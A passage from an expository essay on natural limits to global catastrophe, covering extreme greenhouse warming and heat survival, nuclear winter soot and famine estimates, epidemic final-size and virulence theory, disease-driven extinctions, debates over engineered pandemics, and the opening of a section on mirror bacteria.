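Warming could release carbon not counted in this total, from thawing permafrost, peat and methane frozen under the sea. Hansen calls this a "mini-runaway", because the warming feeds itself until the carbon runs out. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the Earth by about 6 °C over several thousand years. Hansen thinks burning all fossil fuels might set off something similar. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), a paper by Hansen and others, notes that people use "runaway greenhouse" for both a mini-runaway and the Venus-like state. Its simulations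 ruled out a true runaway from any plausible human emissions, but not a mini-runaway.

Hansen estimates that burning all the fossil fuels within a century or two, together with the other greenhouse gases that people release, would have the same effect as raising carbon dioxide to eight times its normal level. That is three doublings, so at 3 °C per doubling the Earth would eventually warm by 9 °C. Hansen's higher figures give 12 to 14 °C. Land would warm about one and a half times as much as the global average.

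### How much heat people can survive

People would begin to die long before the climate came near the emission limit. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat that it must lose to its surroundings. In hot weather it does this mainly by sweating, which works only if the sweat can evaporate. The best measure of this is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. This is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface, and in humid air it is close to the ordinary air temperature.

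The usual limit for survival is a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The body's core is about 37 °C, and the skin must be a little cooler for heat to flow outward. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, sweating can't keep the skin cool enough. Hansen writes that even someone lying naked in a hurricane-force wind would die. A 70-kilogram body that can't lose the 100 watts of heat it produces warms by about 1.5 °C an hour and reaches 42 °C, which is usually fatal, in three to four hours.

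That limit applies to a person at rest, in the shade, with plenty of water and a strong wind. Farm work produces several times as much body heat, and old people sweat less, so many people would be in danger at lower temperatures. Hansen says that even several degrees below 35 °C, a region would be practically impossible to live and work in.

Hansen expects that if people burned all the fossil fuels, some parts of the world would pass 35 °C at some time of the year. Such heat could kill enormous numbers of people who had no cooling, and farming would become impossible across a wider area. The emission limit would not prevent any of this.

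Hansen says burning all the fossil fuels could leave the planet "human-free". The heat alone doesn't support this, because it would be deadly only in some regions and for part of the year. Hansen himself says the Himalayas might become attractive, but he doubts that most people would let a wealthy few take over such places, or that humans could survive the loss of most other species. These are reasons to expect war and hunger, but extinction would require every group in every cool region to die out, including any in an ice-free Antarctica.

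This reply holds only if some regions stay cool. In the moist greenhouse that Popp and colleagues simulated, the average surface temperature was above 57 °C and the poles were much closer in temperature to the tropics. Few places on the surface, if any, would be cool enough for people to live without artificial cooling.

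## Smoke, fuel and nuclear winter

Unlike greenhouse gases, smoke from a nuclear war could cool the Earth's surface by blocking sunlight. Burning cities give off soot, fine particles of black carbon that absorb sunlight. If enough soot reached the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, it could cause a nuclear winter, in which the surface stays cold for years and harvests fail.

Some researchers argue that cities hold too little fuel, or burn too weakly, to send enough soot high into the atmosphere for a nuclear winter. If they are right, this natural limit rules out nuclear winter, at least after a small war. A separate argument is that billions of people could starve, but there would be far too little soot to kill everyone.

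### From warheads to soot

Richard Turco and colleagues published the best-known early model of nuclear winter in 1983. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, lists their assumptions. In the model, fires burned all the fuel in 12,000 square kilometres of city centres, which held 100 kilograms per square metre, and half the fuel in 230,000 square kilometres of less dense urban land, which held 30 kilograms per square metre. Together with burning oil and gas, these fires produced 46 million tonnes of soot, but only about 3.5 million tonnes of it reached the stratosphere.

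The National Academies estimate the soot from a fire by multiplying the area, the fuel, the share that burns and the soot yield. Adding the number of warheads and the share of soot that rises high enough gives

S = N × A × F × C × e × L

where S is the soot in the stratosphere, N is the number of warheads that hit cities, A is the area each one burns, F is the fuel per square metre, C is the share of the fuel that burns, e is the soot from each kilogram burned, and L is the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

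The table applies this to a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, and to a war between the United States and Russia with 100-kiloton warheads. The table's burned areas are based on the Hiroshima firestorm, which covered 11.65 square kilometres, and on the assumption that the burned area grows in proportion to the bomb's power.

| | Regional war, high | Regional war, low | Large war, high | Large war, low |
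| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warheads | 100 | 100 | 4,400 | 2,000 |
| Area burned by each (km²) | 11.65 | 11.65 | 78 | 78 |
| Fuel (kg/m²) | 160 | 10 | 21 | 14 |
| Share burned | all | half | all | half |
| Soot per kg burned | 20 g | 7.7 g | 20 g | 7.7 g |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | all | 28% | all | 28% |
| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | 3.7 | 0.013 | 144 | 2.4 |

The high results are close to the 5 million and 150 million tonnes that most recent studies use. For the regional war, the low result is about 300 times smaller than the high one, and fuel alone accounts for a factor of 16. For the large war, the difference is a factor of about 60, and no single quantity accounts for most of it. The fuel figures for the large war are the low and high ends of a range from a survey of American cities. Brian Toon and colleagues, who work with the climate scientist Alan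 Robock, used the figure of 20 grams of soot in 2019, while 7.7 grams is the average from measurements of burning buildings.

The factors also depend on one another. A fire with little fuel makes less soot and doesn't send it as high, so the share that reaches the stratosphere could be close to zero. The low results could therefore be even lower.

Cities hold a limited amount of fuel, and there are few very dense targets. In the published scenarios, the large war uses about 290 times the explosive power of the regional one but produces only 30 times as much soot.

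The 2,000 warheads in the last column come from the largest of four scenarios that a National Academies committee proposes for future studies. The others have 400, 150 and a single warhead. The committee thought that countries would probably use about half their arsenals, rather than all of them, as some earlier studies assumed. It did no modelling and didn't estimate the soot or deaths from any scenario. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people and the natural systems that feed them would respond. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the panel that presented the report wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases.

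### The dispute over a regional war

Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, modelled a war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, which have less than 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. They found that cooling and reduced rainfall would last for years. Modern cities contain a lot of fuel, and the strong subtropical sun would heat the black smoke until it rose high into the stratosphere. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports that such a war could shorten the growing season by up to 20 days in much of the northern hemisphere in the first year.

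In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos studied the same war and came to the opposite conclusion. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke, rather than assuming how high the smoke would rise, and fed the results into a climate model. In their worst case the fires released 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than in the earlier studies, but most of it didn't stay in the air. Reisner and colleagues found only small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic.

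They deliberately chose an extreme soot yield, assuming that all the carbon in the burning fuel turned into soot. The National Academies equate this to 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. At Toon's 20 grams, the same fires would have produced only about 0.07 million tonnes. An argument from natural limits should treat an uncertain quantity this way, by assuming the value least favourable to its conclusion. But they did the opposite with fuel, assuming only about 10 kilograms per square metre, and fuel largely determines how high the smoke rises. Their result therefore doesn't rule out nuclear winter from fires in a city with much more to burn.

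Robock's group criticised the study in a published comment, and Reisner's group answered in *Reply to comment by Robock et al.* (2019). *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start. Reisner's group argues that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete and would not burn as Hiroshima and Hamburg did. Collapsed buildings would also bury some of the fuel, and rubble made the fires much weaker in the group's simulations.

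In a firestorm, many fires merge into one that burns nearly everything, and its rising column draws in air from all sides. A conflagration is a moving fire driven by the wind, and researchers used to assume its smoke stayed lower than a firestorm's. Toon and colleagues argue that conflagrations might burn as much fuel and send smoke as high as firestorms do.

A third group, Wagman and colleagues (2020), found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that either side could be right, depending on the amount of fuel. They combined a detailed model of smoke plumes with a global climate model. In their simulations, burning 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, which ZME Science compares to three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. With 10 kilograms, the soot stayed in the lower and middle atmosphere, where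 it soon washed out, and had no effect on the global climate.

Real cities probably lie between these figures. A survey of homes in Kanpur, India, found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. At that density, reaching 160 kilograms per square metre of ground would take more than five storeys of housing covering all the land, with no streets. Three-storey homes covering half the land would give 45 kilograms. Shops, warehouses and vehicles would add to this, and one storeroom in the survey held 134 kilograms per square metre.

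That rough figure of 45 is close to the usual threshold for a firestorm. Engineers estimate that a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, little wind, and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel threshold comes from Hiroshima, which had about 39 kilograms per square metre, while Hamburg had around 150. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima, perhaps because the city had less fuel and hills shielded parts of it from the heat.

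Many climate studies assume that every explosion would start a mass fire, which the National Academies consider unlikely. The assumption is particularly doubtful for the large war. Using the table's high figures for the other quantities, 150 million tonnes of soot requires an average of about 22 kilograms of fuel per square metre, roughly half the firestorm threshold. Much of the burning land would fall below that threshold, although some city centres would exceed it.

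### Getting the smoke high enough

The world's wildfires release an estimated 2 to 4 million tonnes of soot every year, nearly as much as in the standard scenario for a regional nuclear war, without causing a nuclear winter. Most of this soot stays low in the atmosphere, where rain removes it within days or weeks.

In 1991, retreating Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan, one of Turco's co-authors in 1983, had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke darkened the skies around the Persian Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere and the wider disaster didn't happen. A shortage of soot probably doesn't explain this, since oil burning on the sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill was measured to produce 39 to 53 grams of soot per kilogram, at least five times the average for buildings. Separate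 well fires are a poor model for a whole city burning at once, but they showed that a huge amount of black smoke doesn't necessarily rise into the stratosphere.

Wildfires have since shown that smoke can reach the stratosphere. Intense heat can create a thunderstorm above a fire, which carries smoke to the edge of the stratosphere. The smoke then absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, a process called self-lofting. After the Australian fires of 2019–20, satellites tracked smoke rising from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite evidence that smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 rose at least 20 kilometres above the bottom of the stratosphere.

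The National Academies used the Australian fires to estimate what share of smoke reaches the stratosphere. They put the total smoke at 7.5 million tonnes, give or take 5 million, and the part that reached the stratosphere at 1.1 million, give or take 0.9 million. Dividing the central figures gives a share of 15 percent, but simulating the uncertainty in both gave an average of 28 percent, give or take 27 percentage points. Not all the Australian fires created thunderstorms, so the share could be higher for an intense city fire, though it could also be much lower for a suburb.

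These fires confirm that sunlight can lift dark smoke, which is an important part of the case for nuclear winter. They don't show that a city fire would carry its smoke high enough for this to begin. The recent Canadian and Australian fires also put only 0.006 to 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, according to Xia and colleagues, whose 2022 famine study is the source of the estimate of 5 billion deaths. The standard regional war scenario would put up at least 250 times as much.

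### How long the cold would last

The share of soot left in the stratosphere after t years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the time after which 37 percent remains. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated a τ of 8.7 years for the 5 million tonnes of soot from a regional nuclear war. Earlier studies had found 4 to 6.5 years. After five years, 56 percent of the soot would remain with a τ of 8.7 years, but only 29 percent with a τ of 4. Particles from tropical volcanic eruptions have a τ of about 2 years, so 8 percent of them remain after five years.

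Soot lasts longer than volcanic particles because sunlight heats it and keeps lifting it. How strongly smoke rises depends on what else is in it. Some nuclear winter simulations assume pure soot, but the rise of the Australian smoke was best reproduced by a mixture of only about 2.5 percent soot, with the rest organic material, which absorbs less sunlight. Pure soot would rise faster and stay up longer, so these simulations may overestimate how long the smoke would last, though nobody knows what mixture a burning city would produce. Several of these studies may also underestimate it, because their climate model replaces stratospheric air faster than observations suggest.

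Hot soot would also damage the ozone layer by warming the stratosphere, which would speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. Mills and colleagues calculated ozone losses of 20 to 50 percent over populated areas, which would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations of 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot to examine the harm to people. Like most research on the later effects, it starts from assumed amounts of soot, so it can't settle the dispute about the fires.

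Coupe and colleagues (2019) simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot and compared the results of two climate models. Schiff calls their study a replay of the 1983 work with modern models. Xia and colleagues used similar climate simulations to estimate the effect on farming. Air over cropland cools by up to 1.5 °C with 5 million tonnes of soot and by up to 14.8 °C with 150 million tonnes. For comparison, the whole Earth was about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age. Thirty times the soot causes only about ten times the cooling, because each added tonne has less sunlight left to block.

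### From cold to famine

Xia and colleagues fed the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. World production of the main crops falls by 7 percent in the first five years after the smallest war, and by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years after the largest. Their estimates of deaths cover six amounts of soot, including these four:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
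| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that all international trade in food stops and that people eat half the grain now fed to animals. The trade assumption matters most for the smallest war. According to the same study, ending trade would leave about 5 percent of the world's population, or 350 million people, without food even if harvests were normal. That is more than the 255 million in the table, so the figure for the smallest war is a poor measure of the effect of soot.

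If countries shared food equally, there would be enough for everyone after the smallest war. There would be enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot if people ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing. Up to that point, whether people starved would depend on what governments and farmers did. With 150 million tonnes, there wouldn't be enough food for everyone however people shared it.

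Xia and colleagues also leave out several things that could change the result. Greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that grow without sunlight could save lives. Shortages of fuel and fertiliser, ultraviolet damage and radioactive fallout would make the famine worse.

A country that started a nuclear war could starve too. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes the argument that a superpower would destroy itself by launching its whole arsenal, even if its enemy never fired back. In the largest war Xia and colleagues modeled, the United States loses about 99 percent of its food supply.

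A global catastrophe is still possible despite the uncertainty about soot. If the estimate for the large war were ten times too high, 15 million tonnes of soot would still reach the stratosphere, close to the amount that leaves 926 million people without food. At 2.4 million tonnes, the low figure in the first table, the cooling would be less than in any of Xia and colleagues' scenarios. Ruling out a worldwide famine would require evidence that most of the uncertain factors are near their low values, and nobody has it.

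### The asteroid and human extinction

People who doubt that nuclear winter could cause extinction often point to the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago. The rock layer from that time contains soot in many parts of the world. Estimates of the total vary widely but are generally many times larger than 150 million tonnes. The impact also threw up dust and sulphur, which blocked more sunlight, yet some mammals, birds, reptiles and fish survived.

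This resembles the argument that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without disaster. The survival of some animals after the impact is good evidence that soot from a nuclear war would not end all animal life, but much weaker evidence that any one species would survive. The impact wiped out most species, including nearly all large land animals, and humans are large land animals. The mammals that survived were mostly small and needed little food. There is also an observation selection effect, because anyone who studies the disaster must descend from something that survived it.

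Humans have stored food, clothing, heating and the ability to fish and farm in many climates, which no dinosaur had. The crop models therefore give a better reason to expect survivors. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study still have food after two years. Australia does comparatively well because its wheat harvest barely falls or may rise.

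The margin remains large in the worst years. The world's food supply in 2010 averaged 2,855 kilocalories per person per day. If it reached the right people, a tenth of that supply would feed about a billion of them on 1,911 kilocalories a day, the minimum Xia and colleagues use. To leave enough for only 10,000 people, the supply would have to shrink by a further factor of 100,000. No plausible change in the soot estimates would do that, and researchers at RAND also judged it very unlikely that nuclear weapons could kill everyone. But this calculation covers only food, and survivors would also need seed, tools and enough order to keep farming for a decade or more.

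## Infection, host deaths and the limits of pandemics

An infectious disease usually needs living people to carry it from one victim to the next, whereas cold and hunger can kill people in isolation. Biologists have inferred three limits on pandemics from this: an epidemic ends before it has infected everyone, a germ that kills too quickly spreads less, and some people are resistant or live out of reach. Each limit holds only under certain conditions, and a few animal diseases have exceeded all three.

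### How an epidemic runs out of people

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 3, the first case infects three people, and those three infect nine more in total. As the disease spreads, more of the people each case meets have already had it, so each case infects fewer people. Once the average drops below one, the epidemic shrinks, and it ends with some people still uninfected.

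*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the final size of an epidemic in a few steps. Suppose a share z of a population of N people eventually catches the disease. Those zN people each transmit it R0 times on average, which makes R0zN transmissions, or R0z for every member of the population. Many of these land on people who have already had the disease and have no effect. If they land at random, the chance that a given person never receives one is e^(−R0z). The people who never receive one are the people who escape, so

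z = 1 − e^(−R0z)

Epidemiologists call this the final-size equation. It can't be solved for z with ordinary algebra, but it can be solved numerically by putting z = 1 into the right-hand side and feeding each answer back in. For an R0 of 2, the first three answers are 0.865, 0.823 and 0.807, and later ones settle at 0.797.

Applied to 8 billion people, the equation gives these results:

| R0 | Share infected | People never infected | Survivors if 99 percent of cases die |
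| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80 percent | 1.6 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94 percent | 480 million | 550 million |
| 10 | 99.995 percent | 360,000 | 80 million |

With an R0 of 10, nearly all the survivors are people who caught the disease and recovered. If it killed every person it infected, only the 360,000 would remain. At an R0 of about 23, the equation leaves fewer than one person uninfected. The limit therefore protects a large part of humanity from a moderately contagious disease, but hardly anyone from an extremely contagious one that is always fatal. (Researchers at RAND have used similar arithmetic about survivors.)

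Deaths can also weaken the limit. When people recover, some of an infected person's contacts are with them and don't spread the disease. When people die instead, and the survivors go on meeting as many living people as before, more of those contacts are with someone who can still catch it. If the disease also kills everyone it infects, the ratio of infected to healthy people keeps rising until nobody is left, at any R0 above 1. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) call it well known that an epidemic can drive its hosts extinct if each host's rate of contact stays constant.

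*Times from infection to disease induced death and their influence* shows that if contacts instead become rarer as the population shrinks, a fatal disease can't drive its hosts extinct, although a very infectious one can still cause a drastic decline. Human contacts would probably become rarer, but not in proportion to the world's population, because people would go on meeting their families and neighbours. Once most towns were empty, though, survivors in remote areas would have nobody to catch the disease from.

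### Differences between people, and isolation

The final-size equation assumes a closed population in which everyone is equally susceptible and mixes evenly. Real populations differ from this, mostly in ways that reduce the number of people infected. *Role of genetic heterogeneity in determining the epidemiological severity of H1N1 influenza* gives a version of the equation for groups that differ in susceptibility. Suppose half the population catches a disease nine times as easily as the other half, with an overall R0 of 3. Under this version, 65 percent of people catch the disease, compared with 94 percent if everyone were equally susceptible. Nearly everyone in the more susceptible half is infected, but two thirds of the other half escape.

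People also change their behaviour when they are frightened. *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* simulates a disease with an R0 of 1.44 and finds that such changes leave about 48 percent of people uninfected; the basic equation would leave 46 percent. That benefit is small, but people would presumably do far more to avoid a disease that killed most of its victims.

A population may have no members resistant to a new disease, but resistance sometimes appears where biologists had little reason to expect it. Tasmanian devils have very little genetic diversity, and a cancer that spreads between them threatens the species. Yet McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, describe rapid evolution in the genes that help devils resist it.

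Isolation gives the most complete protection, because a disease cannot infect a group it never reaches, however high its R0. But isolation protects a group only while it lasts, and it can make the eventual outbreak worse. Many of the extinctions that biologists attribute to disease happened on islands, where populations were small and had never been exposed to the diseases that ships brought in. At least 12 species of Hawaiian land birds disappeared around 1900, about when biologists first detected bird malaria there. Several of the surviving species now live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for malaria to spread.

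### Why the deadliest strain may lose

A germ that kills its host cuts short its own spread, so biologists used to think that diseases naturally become harmless. *Death is overrated* credits Roy Anderson and Robert May with changing that view. In 1982 they argued that a germ can benefit from doing its host some harm if the harm comes with faster transmission or slower recovery.

The argument starts from another way of writing R0, which *The adaptive evolution of virulence* sets out:

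R0 = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

Here S is the density of people who can still catch the disease, and βS is the rate at which one case infects them. The denominator adds the rates of the three ways an infection can end: death from other causes (μ), death from the disease (ν, called virulence here) and recovery (γ). The average length of an infection is 1/(μ + ν + γ).

A germ that multiplies faster inside the body tends to do more damage and also to spread more easily. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, a review written in light of COVID-19, therefore treats both transmission and recovery as depending on virulence. If virulence affected neither, the mildest strain would always have the highest R0.

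An invented example shows how a strain of intermediate virulence can outcompete milder and more virulent ones. In it, μ and γ add up to 0.1 per day, and transmission rises with virulence but levels off, following βS = 2ν/(ν + 0.1).

| | Mild strain | Middle strain | Deadly strain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death rate from the disease, per day | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| New infections per case, per day | 0.18 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
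| Average length of infection | 9 days | 5 days | 0.9 days |
| R0 | 1.7 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Share of cases that die of it | 9 percent | 50 percent | 91 percent |

The middle strain spreads more than five times as fast per day as the mild one, and its infections last more than half as long. The deadly strain spreads less than twice as fast per day as the middle one, but its infections last only a fifth as long. The middle strain would therefore outcompete the others while still killing half the people it infected, so a strain of "intermediate" virulence can be very deadly.

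The argument that natural selection limits virulence depends on transmission levelling off as virulence increases. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains that if transmission rose in direct proportion to virulence, selection would favour the deadliest strain. Most models assume that transmission levels off, but according to *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, few studies have tested this.

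The first evidence for the trade-off came from myxoma virus, which people released in Australia in 1950 to get rid of rabbits. Less deadly strains later replaced the original one. According to *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, biologists first explained this by how long infected rabbits could spread the virus. Rabbits with the deadliest strains soon died and those with the mildest soon recovered, so strains in between kept rabbits infectious for longest. Later work added that a strain's deadliness also affected how fast it spread.

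Rabbits survived a deliberate attempt to destroy them with a virus, which is better evidence than survival of a natural outbreak. But the trade-off explains how deadly the virus eventually became, not how many rabbits died first. A milder strain also might not appear and take over quickly enough to save people. With an R0 of 3 and five days per round of infection, a disease that nothing slowed would go from one case to 8 billion in 21 rounds, or three and a half months. McCallum and colleagues point out that fast-mutating viruses can also become more virulent.

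### Where the trade-off fails

The trade-off between deadliness and spread restrains a disease only if killing the host prevents further infections. Suppose each infected person infects one other person every two days for six days before feeling ill. Each then infects three people before having any symptoms, so R0 is at least 3 even if every patient dies on the seventh day. HIV is an extreme natural example, since people can pass it on for years before they develop AIDS.

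A pathogen that lives harmlessly in one species, called a reservoir, can keep infecting another species however rare that second species becomes. Suppose a reservoir gives each animal in a population of one million a 50 percent chance every year of catching a fatal infection. If births replace none of the losses, about one animal is left after 20 years. Each survivor's risk stays the same as the population shrinks because the infection comes from the reservoir.

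The soil, water or walls of a cave can also be a reservoir. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome infects hibernating bats and survives in their caves when the bats are gone. McCallum and colleagues report that it has wiped out local or regional populations of several North American species since 2006, although European bats seem to have lived with it for thousands of years.

Virulence also depends on circumstances unrelated to evolution. Most saiga antelope in central Asia carry a bacterium that normally does them no harm. In hot and humid weather it can become deadly, and such outbreaks have killed up to 60 percent of the species.

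### Whether disease has caused extinctions

De Castro and Bolker reviewed the theory in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005). In the simplest models, where a parasite has only one host species and spreads less as that host becomes rare, the parasite always dies out before the host. They found that small starting populations and reservoirs, two exceptions to this rule, were the causes most often cited in field studies of actual or threatened extinctions. In a small population, chance events can kill the few animals that survive an epidemic.

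The 3.7 percent figure for disease-related extinctions comes from Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006), who counted 31 cases among 833 extinct plants and animals. McCallum and colleagues think such counts are too low, because nobody tested most of these species for disease while they were alive, and often nothing was left to examine by the time biologists looked for a cause.

Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, is a rare exception because museums kept some of its rats. Two native rat species were abundant there in 1887. Black rats arrived by ship in 1899, people soon saw sick native rats crawling along the footpaths, and by 1908 both native species were gone. Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008) looked for DNA from a trypanosome, a blood parasite that fleas carry between rats, in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*. They found it in 6 of the 18 specimens collected after the black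 rats arrived, and two of those 6 were native rats. They found it in none of the three specimens collected earlier.

The case fits the theory well. Black rats usually survive the parasite, so they could act as a reservoir, and the native rats lived on an island of only 135 square kilometres. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* calls it the only mammal extinction that meets reasonable criteria for blaming disease. But the evidence is thin. Even if a third of the rats had carried the parasite all along, there would be about a 30 percent chance that all three early specimens would test clean. Those three specimens also belong to one native species and the two infected native rats to the other. Both laboratories confirmed the infection in only one of those two rats.

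Black rats might instead have eaten the native rats or taken their food. Wyatt and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because the island's native shrew, which the parasite would not be expected to infect, was still alive in 1985.

The strongest evidence that a disease can destroy species comes from amphibians. A fungus that probably originated in Asia, and that people spread through the live animal trade, causes the deadly skin disease chytridiomycosis. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked it to declines in at least 501 species. Of these, 90 are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild and another 124 have lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. The fungus escapes the usual limits on disease because it stays deadly, infects many species, and persists in water and in hosts that tolerate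 it, including tadpoles.

Lambert, Womack and their co-authors (2020) tried and failed to reproduce the evidence for the 501 species. When they rebuilt the ratings from the published data, more than half of the species moved to a different category of evidence, many down to expert opinion alone. They also could not confirm the rating for more than three quarters of the 23 species said to have the best evidence. Scheele and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss* that this reassessment was too narrow and that their conclusions stood.

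The criticism matters much less here than it does for counting the species the fungus has destroyed, because a few sound cases are enough to refute the claim that disease can't wipe out a species. Lambert and Womack accept that the fungus has "irrefutably harmed amphibians". Even if the fungus caused all 90 disputed extinctions, it wiped out only a little over 1 percent of known amphibian species.

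Species with large ranges also declined less. Scheele and colleagues suggest that a large range is more likely to include places too dry or otherwise unsuitable for the fungus, though they add that a species' disappearance is easier to confirm in a small area. Humans are far more like a widespread frog species than a rat species confined to an island. They number in the billions, live in nearly every climate, and can recognise an epidemic and keep away from one another. That makes extinction by a natural disease very unlikely, but it wouldn't prevent losses on the scale of the worst amphibian declines. Few of those amphibian species are recovering. Scheele and colleagues estimate that a typical species has less than a 1 in 10 chance of showing any recovery after losing more than 90 percent of its numbers.

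### The dispute over engineered pandemics

The virulence trade-off describes what natural selection favours, so it offers no protection against a designed pathogen, at least until the pathogen has spread for long enough to evolve. The same is true of mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules. The final-size equation and isolation still apply whatever the disease's origin, because they depend on how people meet. But an attacker might try to reach people whom a natural outbreak would miss.

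The philosopher Toby Ord considers engineered pandemics one of the greatest threats to human survival this century. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) quotes and disputes an interview in which Ord argues that cheaper biotechnology could multiply the number of people able to cause a worldwide catastrophe by thousands or millions. A larger group is more likely to include one of the very few people who would want to cause one. If one person in 100 million would do it, a group of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person, while a group of 10 million has about a 1 in 10 chance.

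This arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that everyone in the larger group could do it. Cheaper tools might let many more people start a dangerous outbreak while leaving almost nobody able to create a disease that kills everyone. Creating such a disease is much harder, as the survivor figures show.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of posts that leading estimates of the risk of human extinction are exaggerated. In an earlier post he wrote that experts widely consider the risk from biology this century to be quite low. He cited a group of health researchers at King's College London, an expert panel that one of them had convened, and a paper on do-it-yourself biology. A reader who generally admired his work replied that three sources can't establish what most experts think.

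Thorstad also used COVID-19 as a comparison. Another reader objected that COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5 percent of the people it infected, so repeating it 10,000 times would be a poor guide to the danger from pandemics in general. It would be more useful to ask how many of 10,000 different natural pandemics would kill more than half of those infected. Nobody knows the answer, and knowing it would not settle the same question for engineered pandemics.

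Some of the disagreement is about timing. One commenter suggested that the sceptical experts mean such an attack is extremely unlikely in the near future, a claim that people worried about the longer term can accept. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that future attacks may not resemble past ones. He expects the amount of knowledge, skill and money needed to start a catastrophic pandemic to keep falling. If he is right, the small number of deaths from past biological attacks is weak evidence about future attacks, much as the record of natural hazards is weak evidence about new technology.

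The two sides also often discuss different outcomes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that someone with an easy way to kill millions of people will sooner or later use it. The article notes that the evidence for such warnings is limited because no attack of this kind has happened. None of the biological limits rules out an attack that kills millions, so Amodei could be right to worry even if Thorstad is right that estimates of extinction risk are too high.

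Kaufman's proposed defences would help against either outcome. He wants systems that detect pathogens spreading without obvious symptoms, much better and cheaper protective equipment for essential workers, and faster ways to test vaccines. Early detection would give isolated communities time to close themselves off before the disease arrived, and protective equipment would reduce the number of people each case infects. Cutting that number from 3 to 2 would raise the share of people who never catch the disease from 6 percent to 20 percent. One reader replied to Kaufman that future risk depends both on how quickly people adopt such measures and on how easy attacks become.

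## Mirror bacteria and the limits once thought to contain them

Biologists worked out the usual limits on disease by studying germs and hosts that share a common chemistry. Mirror bacteria would not share it, because their molecules would all be mirror images of the ordinary ones. Some scientists once hoped to make these bacteria and expected them to be harmless outside the laboratory. In December 2024, 38 researchers, including several who had hoped to make them, argued in *Science* that the usual limits might not contain mirror bacteria.

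### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property called chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed components. Nobody knows why life uses this arrangement rather than its mirror image, which should work equally well.

Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares them to hands and gloves, since a left glove won't fit a right hand. Mirror-image glucose, for example, tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories because our enzymes can't break it down.

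On its own, a mirror bacterium would work just as well as the ordinary bacterium it was copied from. It would grow on ordinary food exactly as well as that ordinary bacterium grows on mirror-image food. Researchers can therefore test some claims about mirror bacteria by growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image food, without making any mirror bacteria.

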